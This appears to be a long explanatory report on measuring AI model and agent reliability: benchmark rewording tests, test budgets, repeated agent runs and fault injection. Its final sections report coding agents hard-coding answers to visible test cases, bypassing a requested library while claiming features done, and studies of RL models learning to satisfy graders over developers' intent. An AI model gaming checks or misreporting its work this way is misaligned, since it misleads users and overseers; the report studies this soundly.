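In tests of 22 leading models, NIST similarly separated variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. These averages did not show that the models' results varied more on any one logic puzzle than on any one table problem. Repeated runs matter even more for agents, because small early differences can grow over a long task.

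### Rewording a whole benchmark

Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, proposed a test called C-BOD that looks for overfitting by rewording an entire benchmark. A language model rewrites every question but leaves the answer options alone. The tested model then answers both versions, and the tester counts b, the questions it gets right only in the original wording, and c, those it gets right only in the new wording. Questions with the same result in both versions don't affect the test, which calculates

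χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If rewording makes no difference overall, χ² will exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time. Suppose a model scores 78% on 1,000 original questions and 75% on the reworded ones. If b is 80 and c is 50, χ² is 6.9, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If b is 200 and c is 170, the drop is still 3 points, but χ² is 2.4 because more results changed in both directions.

The researchers tested 27 open models and five OpenAI models on MMLU. After Claude 3.5 Haiku reworded the questions, 22 of the open models and all five OpenAI models did significantly worse. On average, the 27 open models lost 2.15% of their correct answers. The best OpenAI model, GPT-5-mini, fell from 90.6% to 88.4%. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so even very small drops can be statistically significant. A few rows of the results are inconsistent. In one, a model's accuracy appears to rise slightly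 while its number of correct answers falls by 320.

Larger and more accurate models tended to lose a greater share of their correct answers after rewording, which Cohen-Inger and colleagues took as a sign that they relied more on the benchmark's phrasing. Guessing could produce the same pattern. Suppose rewording makes every model lose 5% of the answers it really knows, and that models otherwise guess among four options. A model that knows 80% of the answers would fall from 85% to 82%, losing 3.5% of its correct answers. One that knows only 4% would fall from 28.0% to 27.9%, losing about 0.5%. The two models are equally fragile, but the weaker one loses a smaller share because most of its correct answers were guesses to begin with.

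### Whether a drop means overfitting

C-BOD flags a model as overfitted if it does significantly worse on the reworded questions. That conclusion is too strong, because a model that has never seen a benchmark may also find some wordings harder than others. The researchers wrote that overfitting was probably not yet strongly affecting GPQA, a newer benchmark. But four of the six models they tested on it lost between 9% and 15% of their correct answers after mild rewording, a larger share than any model lost on MMLU. The comparison is rough, because GPQA is small and a different model reworded it, but it suggests that rewording can lower scores for reasons other than familiarity with a benchmark.

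Errors in the rewording are another possible cause. The researchers used a model to check the new questions, corrected the roughly 1 to 2% it flagged as faulty, and reviewed about a fifth of the MMLU questions by hand. They missed at least one error. In an example in the paper, "divided by the reciprocal of the larger integer" became "divided by the larger integer", which is a different calculation, but the researchers treat the model's wrong answer as a possible sign of overfitting. If 1% of the reworded questions had such errors, they could account for nearly half of GPT-5-mini's 2.2-point drop.

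A better test applies the same rewording to new questions that the model can't have seen, as Chen and colleagues did with newer coding tasks:

excess drop = drop from rewording the old questions − drop from rewording the new questions

Suppose rewording lowers a model's score from 90% to 86% on an old benchmark and from 85% to 82% on matching new questions. The 3-point drop on the new questions reflects brittleness or harder wording. Only the extra 1-point drop on the old benchmark suggests overfitting to its text, and with a few hundred questions, even that could be chance.

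### Dividing a test budget

Every extra wording costs money, so a team has to decide whether to spend its runs on more items or more conditions. If the items and conditions are random samples of those the system will meet, the variance of the mean score is approximately

σ_I² ÷ n + σ_C² ÷ m + σ_R² ÷ N

Here n is the number of items, m is the number of conditions and N is the total number of runs. σ_I is the standard deviation between items, σ_C is the standard deviation between conditions, and σ_R covers the remaining variation, including chance and wordings that suit some items better than others.

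If formats differ by a standard deviation of 3 points, a test in one format has a standard error of at least 3 points, however many items it includes. Using nine formats cuts this part of the error to 3 ÷ √9 = 1 point. The table compares four ways to use 900 runs when σ_I is 30 points, σ_C is 3 and σ_R is 26, which are plausible values for a model that scores about 80%.

| Design | Standard error of the mean score |
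|---|---|
| 900 items, all in one format | 3.3 points |
| 100 items, each in the same nine formats | 3.3 points |
| 300 items, each in the same three formats | 2.6 points |
| 900 items, divided equally among nine formats | 1.7 points |

Dividing the items among the formats works best because it covers many items and many formats. But each item then appears in only one format, so the team can't see which answers change with the format or calculate a brittleness score. A sensible compromise is to run a small subset of items in every format and divide the rest among the formats.

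A team can also use the small subset to estimate σ_C. Suppose it runs 100 items in each of several formats, and the format scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. With σ_R at 26, chance and item-specific effects alone would contribute 26 ÷ √100 = 2.6 points. The estimate of σ_C, the standard deviation between formats, is therefore √(4² − 2.6²), or about 3 points.

These calculations matter only if the format will vary in use. If a product always sends its questions in one template, the team should test that template, and the difference from other formats isn't an error. When comparing two models, the team should use the same items and formats for both, so that any effect the models share cancels out. Several formats are still necessary because the ranking changes in *Brittlebench* show that format effects often differ between models.

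### Reporting the mean, the spread and the worst case

Once a team has several scores, it has to decide how to summarise them. Here are invented results for two models in five formats:

| Model | Scores | Mean | Best | Worst | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86, 85, 84, 83, 67 | 81.0 | 86 | 67 | 19 |
| B | 80, 80, 79, 79, 78 | 79.2 | 80 | 78 | 2 |

Model A is better for a developer who controls the template and can choose the best one. If users write their own prompts, the mean matters most, provided the test uses each format about as often as users do. Model B is safer where failure in one format would have serious consequences. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) found such a difference among 20 real models. On one benchmark, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 when each used its best instruction, but did worse on average because many paraphrases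 lowered their scores. The paper recommends choosing the summary measure to suit the purpose of the test.

Selection exaggerates both the best and worst scores, just as it inflates the score of the best of several versions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) found that prompt rankings were unstable, particularly on small test sets. A team should therefore retest the best or worst format on new items before relying on its score. It should also report how many formats it tested, since the worst of three isn't comparable with the worst of thirty.

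### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on AI 800-2, the agency's draft guidance on automated benchmark tests. According to Princeton University's comment, the draft discusses prompt sensitivity and mentions sensitivity analyses, which repeat a test under different settings. The comment also quotes a passage on how prompt format can cause random or systematic variation that the statistical analysis may leave out. The Princeton researchers asked NIST to go further by making repeated runs and systematic rewording part of the test protocol, and by recommending that reports include how scores change.

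The International Network, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, built on that draft in its guidance of July 2026. It recommends running several trials per item, and suggests using the mean for typical performance and worst-case figures for risk assessment. It also tells evaluators to tune prompts on items that don't count towards the final score. It suggests starting with a split of 70 to 80% of items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final test, but notes that the number of items matters more than the percentage. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a final test of 50 would leave a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for a model that scores 80%.

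The Network's guidance doesn't ask evaluators to average over several wordings. An evaluator could follow it closely, run every question ten times in one carefully tuned format, and report a narrow margin of error. If scores differ by 3 points between formats, the repeated runs would not reduce that part of the uncertainty.

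## Testing agents with repeated runs, tool faults and changed environments

An agent may take dozens of steps, each building on earlier ones, using tools that can break or change, so its result depends on more than the wording of its instructions. It can also take a different route each time it attempts the same task, even at a temperature of zero. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a coding agent attempted each of 980 web development tasks twice at that setting, and 113 of them (11.5%) passed once and failed once. Testers therefore run each task several times, break tools on purpose and alter the agent's environment.

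### Success once and success every time

Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of completing a task on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of eight runs succeeds is 1 − 0.1⁸, or practically 100%, but the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The first figure matters if a programmer can check all eight results and keep one that works, and the second matters if the agent handles the same request from eight customers.

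If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the usual estimates for k runs are

success in at least one of k runs = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

success in all k runs = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 6 successes in 8 runs and k = 2, these are 96% and 54%. The tester then averages each estimate over all the tasks. Both predict future runs only if runs are independent, and eight runs during one server outage would not be.

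Raising an agent's average score to the power of eight can give a very misleading estimate of how often it succeeds in all eight runs, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always completes 90 of 100 tasks and never completes the other 10 averages 90%, and it also succeeds in all eight runs on 90% of tasks. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) gives results for real agents on audit tasks. The last column shows what the rate of success in every run would be if all tasks were equally hard.

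| Model | One run | At least one of eight | All eight | All eight, if tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | 44% | 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66% | 82% | 31% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 64% | 18% | 0.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% | 18% | Under 0.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had the same average, but Astra had more tasks that it completed at least once and fewer that it completed in every run. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched Sol on tasks completed in every run, despite a much lower average.

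The ranking of two agents can reverse when they must complete a task on every run rather than at least once. *Bank-World* (2026) ran 25 banking tasks eight times each. In one setting, a Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none every time, while a Claude Opus model completed 17 at least once and 6 every time.

Consistency also depends on the tasks. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It completed 42 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none, so the share it completed every time (84%) was close to its average success rate (87%). *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends reporting the average and both repeated-run measures, with their uncertainty. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers report only an average, often from a single run.

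### Measuring consistency separately from accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) proposed twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, code or files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times.

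Their measure of outcome consistency is

C_out = mean over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task.

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1 |

Outcome consistency is as high for an agent that always fails as for one that always succeeds. Suppose an agent fails every run on 95 of 100 tasks and succeeds in one run out of five on each of the remaining tasks. Its accuracy is 1% and its outcome consistency is 0.97. An agent that completes each task in four runs out of five has an accuracy of 80% and a consistency of 0.36. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which lists the study's results, the least accurate agent completed 16.7% of tasks but had a consistency of 0.80, higher than the scores of ten of the other 14 agents.

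Rabanser and colleagues wanted to separate consistency from accuracy because developers can find and isolate a fixed set of failures more easily than random ones. This separation means a consistency score is of little use unless accuracy is reported with it.

With few runs, the formula also makes agents look steadier than they are. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but over five runs it will score 0.2 on average. An earlier version made agents look less steady than they are, because it gave 0 to any task on which the five runs didn't all agree. The researchers corrected it after four readers pointed out the error.

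Three further measures compare how the agent worked across runs. The first compares the mix of actions in two runs. The second compares the order of those actions by counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other. For example, the runs "search, read, edit, test" and "read, search, edit, test" have the same mix but score only 0.5 for order, because two of the four steps need replacing. The third measures how much cost, time and tool use vary between runs.

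### Three tests of robustness

For robustness, Rabanser and colleagues calculated the same ratio under three kinds of change:

R = accuracy under changed conditions ÷ ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1

A fall from 80% to 72% gives 0.9, and so does a fall from 20% to 18%.

In the fault test, a program between the agent and its tools gives each call a 20% chance of a fault. Nine in ten of these faults are obvious errors, such as timeouts, server errors, rate limits and lost connections. The rest are incomplete, malformed or empty responses.

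This test is much milder than it sounds because few faults reach the agent. In the published pseudocode, the program retries a selected call up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it returns an error to the agent. With 20% of calls selected, a fault reaches the agent on only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls, and a task with ten calls has about a 19% chance of including at least one such fault.

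The environment test changes how information looks but not what it means, for instance by reordering fields, renaming parameters or using another date format. On τ-bench, "flight_number" might become "flightNumber" and "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM". On GAIA, the test also alters the question's text, so it overlaps with the third test.

In that test, GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitate casual typing, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. A filter then removed stray formatting and very short outputs, but it would not catch a change in meaning. In one published example, the original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. One rewrite includes the name Paris, which gives away a step of the task.

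### Harsher and quieter faults

Other studies found much larger effects. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested agents that connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Most of the faults were permanent, so retrying didn't help, and the average task score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A model with 120 billion parameters lost at least as large a share of its score as one with 20 billion. The software around the model appeared to matter more than model size, though the study compared only two sizes from one model family. When a permanent fault makes a task impossible, the best an agent can do is report the problem, and a good test would give credit for that.

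Faults that produce no error message can be harder to handle. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, recorded the responses of an agent's real tools and replayed them with one of 12 faults added, which let developers test a remedy against the same fault. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Most failures came from agents confidently using wrong data. For the weakest agent, adding retries raised success on timeouts from as low as 30% to 100%. No remedy helped it much with out-of-date data, where it succeeded three or four times in ten.

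Applying faults at a fixed rate per step makes longer tasks look more fragile, even if the agent handles each fault equally well. If each step has a 10% chance of a fault, a three-step task has a 27% chance of at least one fault, and a 20-step task has an 88% chance. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) applies faults by step in this way and uses the same set of random seeds for every method to make the comparison fair.

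### Results for the 15 models

Most models scored close to 1 for fault and environment robustness. Prompt robustness varied much more, especially on GAIA, where a slight misreading can lead an agent to run an entirely different search. The fault test was mild, which probably explains part of this contrast.

Outcome consistency was modest, even for the newest models. Agents tended to take a similar mix of actions on each run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs differ more.

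To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent to rate its confidence after every task. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and success rates, improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination, or how often a success received a higher rating than a failure, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. An agent's average confidence can therefore be close to its overall success rate even when its individual ratings do not reliably separate successes from failures.

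Recent models also broke fewer safety rules, based on GPT-4o's grading of their run records. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations on τ-bench.

### Has reliability improved less than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. For predictability they used the Brier score:

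P = 1 − mean of (c − y)²

Here c is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The table shows four agents from the tracker. The final column gives the overall score recalculated with discrimination instead of the Brier score.

| Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability | Overall, using discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
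| 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The gains in reliability look small on this scale because even the least accurate agent scores 0.69 for reliability, mainly because it has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. The second agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 70% smaller than that of the last agent in the table for accuracy, and 58% smaller for reliability. Across all 15 agents, the two scores correlate at about 0.92.

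However, much of that correlation comes from the Brier score, which rises with accuracy even if the agent's confidence becomes no more informative. An agent that always reports 90% confidence scores 0.35 if it completes 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it completes 80%. If discrimination replaces the Brier score, the most accurate agent is no more reliable overall than the one that completed 27.6% of tasks. The choice of measure can therefore change how large the gap between accuracy and reliability appears.

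Counting the tasks an agent completes in all k runs would give a different result from outcome consistency. Suppose one agent always completes the same 20 of 100 tasks and always fails the rest, while its successor always completes 80 and always fails the other 20. Outcome consistency is 1 for both, but users can depend on the successor for four times as many tasks. The study supports the claim that more accurate agents aren't necessarily steadier or better at recognising their own errors, but not the claim that they are hardly more dependable in use.

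In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their measures are partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running any experiments. They also accept that reliability could improve more slowly than accuracy without its progress being slow in absolute terms. If the trend continued in a straight line, reliability would be perfect in about three years, but they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

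The newest models in the final study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, fit the original conclusion, as they were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applied some of the same measures to five agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which had to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The more accurate agents were also more consistent. This is almost unavoidable when accuracy is high, since an average success rate of 93%, as in this test, guarantees a true outcome consistency of at least 0.74. The agents' average confidence was only 32%, and none could distinguish its successes from its failures better than chance.

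Later tests still find large differences in consistency between agents. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 50 tasks repeatedly. Results varied on 18% of them for the steadiest agent, GPT-Sol, and on 46% for the least steady, Sonnet. In another set of repeats, covering 87 tasks that included these 50, Sonnet's results varied on only 25%. Estimates of consistency are therefore uncertain, and a ranking based on one set of repeats may not hold.

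### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

One agent on the tracker broke a rule on about 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53 on a scale that ends at 1. This still gives it a high safety score of 1 − 0.06 × 0.53 = 0.97. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, causing the worst kind of harm on 1% of tasks would lower an agent's overall score by only 0.0025. The researchers therefore report safety separately and treat any decline in it as a breach of a hard limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all its measures separate and also requires minimum results that testers set before the runs begin.

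### When a different path is harmless

Variation in an agent's path between runs is harmless if the result is correct, every required step happens in time, and the cost stays within limits. An agent that checks the baggage rules before looking up flights on one run, and afterwards on the next, scores lower for consistent action order, but this makes no difference to the customer. Variation can also help, because an agent with several methods may get round an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. But an agent that sometimes issues a refund before checking the customer's identity has a serious fault, even if every refund happens to go to the right person.

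Rabanser and colleagues allow users to leave path consistency out of the average for open-ended or creative work. Auditors who need to follow what an agent did may want it to keep to one path. In most other cases, a tester can write down the few orderings that matter and check those directly.

### Comparing two versions of an agent

Repeated runs also help a team find what an update has broken. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent completes in every run, in some runs and in none. It compares two settings with a paired test, the kind C-BOD uses for reworded questions. If a new version gains 14 always-completed tasks and loses 4, χ² is (14 − 4)² ÷ 18 = 5.6, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. Developers can examine the four lost tasks, which a higher average would have hidden.

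Both versions need fresh runs, because a list of tasks that the old version always completed will include some it completed by luck. If the team tests only the new version on that list, the new version will appear to do worse on some tasks even if nothing has changed.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, since earlier results may no longer apply. The advice also covers changes the team didn't make, such as a supplier renaming a field in its data.

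## Systems built to pass the checks they can see

A team that retests an agent after every change soon has a fixed list of checks. The programmer, coding agent or training process that produces the next version can then optimize for passing those checks instead of fulfilling the original request, even when every check is correct.

A system can pass its checks without meeting the full requirement, because checks cover only part of it. Suppose a customer wants a program that answers questions about any sales database, and supplies two databases as examples. A general program would pass both examples, but so would one with both sets of answers written into it. The second program is often easier to produce, and both would get the same scores on the examples. Developers who reuse a test set fit it by keeping versions that happened to do well on it. A coding agent can fit its checks much more directly,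 by writing code that handles only those cases.

### Agents built from a few examples

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 25 tasks that involved building or improving other agents. In ten creation tasks, the coding agent started with an empty workspace and a written requirement, such as one for an agent that translates scientific PDFs. In ten editing tasks, it added features to existing software. For each of these 20 tasks, it saw two example cases and could submit its work several times to get scores and comments on those cases. The researchers then froze the product and ran it on six held-out cases. In the five optimisation tasks, the coding agent tried to raise a working agent's score on an existing benchmark. It saw 10 to 50 cases, and the researchers held out 25 to 100 more from the same pool.

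Five models attempted every commission. Eleven of the 50 creation runs finished development scoring at least 90 out of 100 on the visible cases, but their products averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. In the optimisation tasks, the chosen versions scored an average of 13.1 points higher than the starting agent on visible cases and 1.8 points higher on held-out cases.

One of the eleven was a database agent written by Qwen3.6, a small open model. The 2,073-line program looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran queries written for those requests, with dates hard-coded. Its development score rose from 38 to 99 over ten rounds and ended at 96. All six runs failed on the held-out cases, which used other databases. Five stopped after a hundredth of a second because the program didn't recognise the type of request.

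The fitting was less blatant on PinchBench, a benchmark of office tasks. Two DeepSeek models wrote separate instructions for the kinds of task they could see and used keywords to choose which instructions to use. Their agents gained 8.1 and 59.4 points on the visible tasks but lost 15.2 and 15.1 points on the held-out ones. The first agent did worse than the starting agent on 17 held-out tasks and better on seven, which could just about be chance. The second did worse on 20 and better on six, which chance is unlikely to explain. Even on the visible tasks, the first agent's average rose from 72.8 to 76.5 while its score on one meeting summary fell from 97 to 0.

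Working from visible feedback can also improve held-out performance. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, one DeepSeek model traced a score of zero to a missing authorisation header in its agent's requests. It restored the header, improved the way the agent read responses and revised its research instructions. The revised agent's held-out score was 46%, compared with 18% for the starting agent.

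### What the gap includes

The optimisation cases came from one pool, so the difference between 13.1 and 1.8 points is a generalisation gap in the strict sense. Part of the gap probably comes from selection, because each run kept the best of up to five versions and, on four of the five benchmarks, compared them on only 10 or 20 cases. If five equally good versions each had a 50% chance of passing each of 20 cases, the top scorer would average about 13 points above its true pass rate if their errors were independent, and about half that if the errors had a correlation of 0.75. In 19 of the 25 runs, the winning version led the next best by at most one solved case. But Wang and colleagues examined the code and logs and found agents specialised to the visible cases in 14 runs, so selection isn't the whole explanation.

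The creation and editing gaps need a different interpretation because their held-out cases were designed to test parts of the written requirement that the two examples left out. A product could do badly on these cases because its builder had fitted it to the examples or had never built those parts.

Many products also failed for simpler reasons. Of 270 held-out runs of newly created agents, 157 (58%) produced nothing the researchers could grade, nearly always because the program stopped with an error or ran out of time. Almost half of these failures were crashes within the first second, some because the program tried to install software in a folder where the rules forbade it. Unlike the database agent, which worked on the examples and crashed on everything else, a program that crashes on every input is broken rather than overfitted.

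In the editing tasks, 28 of the 33 delivered products left some requested feature missing, unused or incomplete, while 13 showed signs of fitting the visible cases. In eight of ten runs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro delivered a product with a fault it had been told about in comments on the visible cases. Overfitting can't explain those faults, because the visible checks had caught them. In the creation and optimisation tasks, builders claimed completion in 40 final reports, nine of which contradicted the builder's own records.

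### Whether more examples help

An obvious remedy is to show the builder more cases. Wang and colleagues tried this on two creation tasks, with three builds for each number of examples. They tested all the builds of a task on the same four held-out cases.

| Visible examples | PDF translation, average score | Slide-making, average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 15.2 |

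The first two examples helped a lot, perhaps because they showed the builder how the evaluator would run the product and what files it expected. Two more didn't help. Scores varied widely between builds, so the fall in the slide-making score isn't good evidence that extra examples do harm. The standard deviation reached 29 points for PDF translation with four examples, so three builds could fail to reveal a large benefit. Telling the builder to write and run its own additional cases raised the averages by 9.7 and 1.6 points, both within the normal variation between builds.

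The same uncertainty affects the main results, which come from one build per model and task. When the researchers repeated eight tasks three times, GPT-5.6 Sol's products for one task scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Language models graded the creation and editing tasks, and each judge came from the same model family as at least one builder. The rankings of the builders are therefore unreliable, but the gap between visible and held-out scores appeared again in the repeated builds. Two of GPT-5.6 Sol's database agents scored 99 on visible cases but 11.0 and 6.5 on held-out ones. The study didn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

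### A perfect score for an unused library

A product can also pass nearly every behavioural test without being what the customer asked for. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, studied this at Microsoft with GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. They asked the agent to take an interactive data table built with the web framework React and rebuild it in another framework, Angular. The result had to be a reusable library that other programmers could include in their own applications.

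The original table served as the specification, and 222 automated tests compared the new table's behaviour with it. The original passed all 222, so no test required behaviour that differed from the specification. Agents with access to the tests could see each test's name and result, but not its source code. Each agent ran three times in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Claude scores | Claude runs with library code unused or missing | GPT scores | GPT runs with library code unused or missing |
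|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests available | 177, 165, 189 | 0 of 3 | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 3 |
| Tests available, with advice not to treat them as the goal | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 3 | 221, 222, 161 | 2 of 3 |
| Tests available, without that advice | 222, 222, 222 | 2 of 3 | 222, 221, 221 | 3 of 3 |

The GPT run that scored 161 had access to the tests but never ran them. The other 11 runs with access all scored 221 or 222.

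Tests can observe a table's behaviour only when a program displays it, so the tests ran on a demonstration program that was supposed to use the library. In seven of the 11 high-scoring runs, the agent wrote some of the tested functions directly into the demonstration instead. Ma and colleagues checked four functions in each run: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and keyboard navigation. In 12 of these 44 cases, the library had working code for the function, but the demonstration never called it. In another eight, the library had no working code for the function. One GPT-5.5 product was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library. It passed 221 tests, and the agent listed sorting, selection and resizing among the finished parts in its final message.

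To confirm these findings, the researchers used ablation, which means removing or disabling a part to see what depends on it. They replaced the relevant library function with one that did nothing, then reran the tests for that function.

| Library code disabled | Tests passed before | Tests passed after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, column resizing | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, column resizing | 29 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
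| GPT-5.5, keyboard navigation | 34 of 34 | 27 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, keyboard navigation | 34 of 34 | 19 of 34 |

The two resizing rows come from runs that both scored 222. Claude's demonstration relied on its library for resizing, while GPT-5.5's did not. Disabling the unused code did not change the test results in any of the 12 cases.

Hiding the tests altogether would not have been a good solution. Without them, the agents wrote unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and missed 33 to 74 of the 222 behaviours. With visible tests, the tables worked much better, but the agents gave up the structure the customer had requested.

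The comparison with the no-test condition is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers wrote the demonstrations for those six libraries themselves and connected them to the library code, so the agents could not bypass that code. One demonstration at first supplied navigation that the library lacked, and correcting this lowered the score from 170 to 148.

The sample is also small, with 18 runs on one component. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in five of the six runs with tests available, and Claude did so in two of six. If the agents were equally prone to this, GPT-5.5 would still lead by at least this much about one time in eight by chance. Claude did it only when the advice was missing, but three runs per condition are too few to show that the advice helped. The agents also had different default instructions and tools, so the difference may not come from the models themselves. The experiment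 shows that correct tests can lead to this result, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

### When a model learns to satisfy its grader

Reinforcement learning on many graded tasks may also teach a model a general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards what they intended.

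The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two by changing what the model believed:

1. Make two copies of the same checkpoint.
2. Fine-tune one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. Fine-tune the other on documents that reverse these preferences.
3. Give both copies a coding task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise.
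4. Compare how often each copy breaks the promise.

They applied this to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. At an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded completion broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. At a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, far more than chance would explain with about 300 attempts per figure.

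A second set of tests used harmless preferences about coding style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's supposed preference over that of users or developers more often, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. When the documents contrasted two non-graders, the results changed comparatively little during training. This suggests that training specifically increased sensitivity to the grader.

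These were research checkpoints, so the figures don't describe the released o3. The effect may also depend on the model. A course project by vigji, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the effect. One small project can't disprove the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect.

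Ordinary held-out tasks may not reveal reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgement will do well on new tasks too. Even an independent score helps only if it measures something that a model trying to please a grader would get wrong.

### Why variety alone is not a cure

The standard remedy for a shortcut is to broaden the training data. For example, if a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows, developers can add pictures of cows on beaches. Højmark and colleagues argue that this may not work for reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward still earns full reward on new tasks, however unusual, so training doesn't penalise the reward-seeking.

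More varied training could even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, proposes a similar hypothesis based on a toy model. In that model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments were diverse enough.

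Spreading the same amount of training over more environments leaves fewer updates that can reinforce a trick that works in only one of them. Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates spread evenly over ten environments. Such a trick can gain from 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it can gain from only ten. A strategy that works in every environment can gain from all 10,000 updates in both cases.

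The same pressure favours useful general skills, such as arithmetic or careful reading, so this isn't a reason to train narrowly. Varied environments should still discourage a model from relying on the quirks of one tool or file layout. But they can't be expected to remove a dependence on graders, because every training environment has a grader.

Variety is more useful when it makes the unwanted strategy fail. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. With their first two rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, which proved harder to exploit. They also mixed in models with nothing planted in them, on which an auditor that always reports a problem does badly, and found these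 models necessary for keeping false alarms rare.

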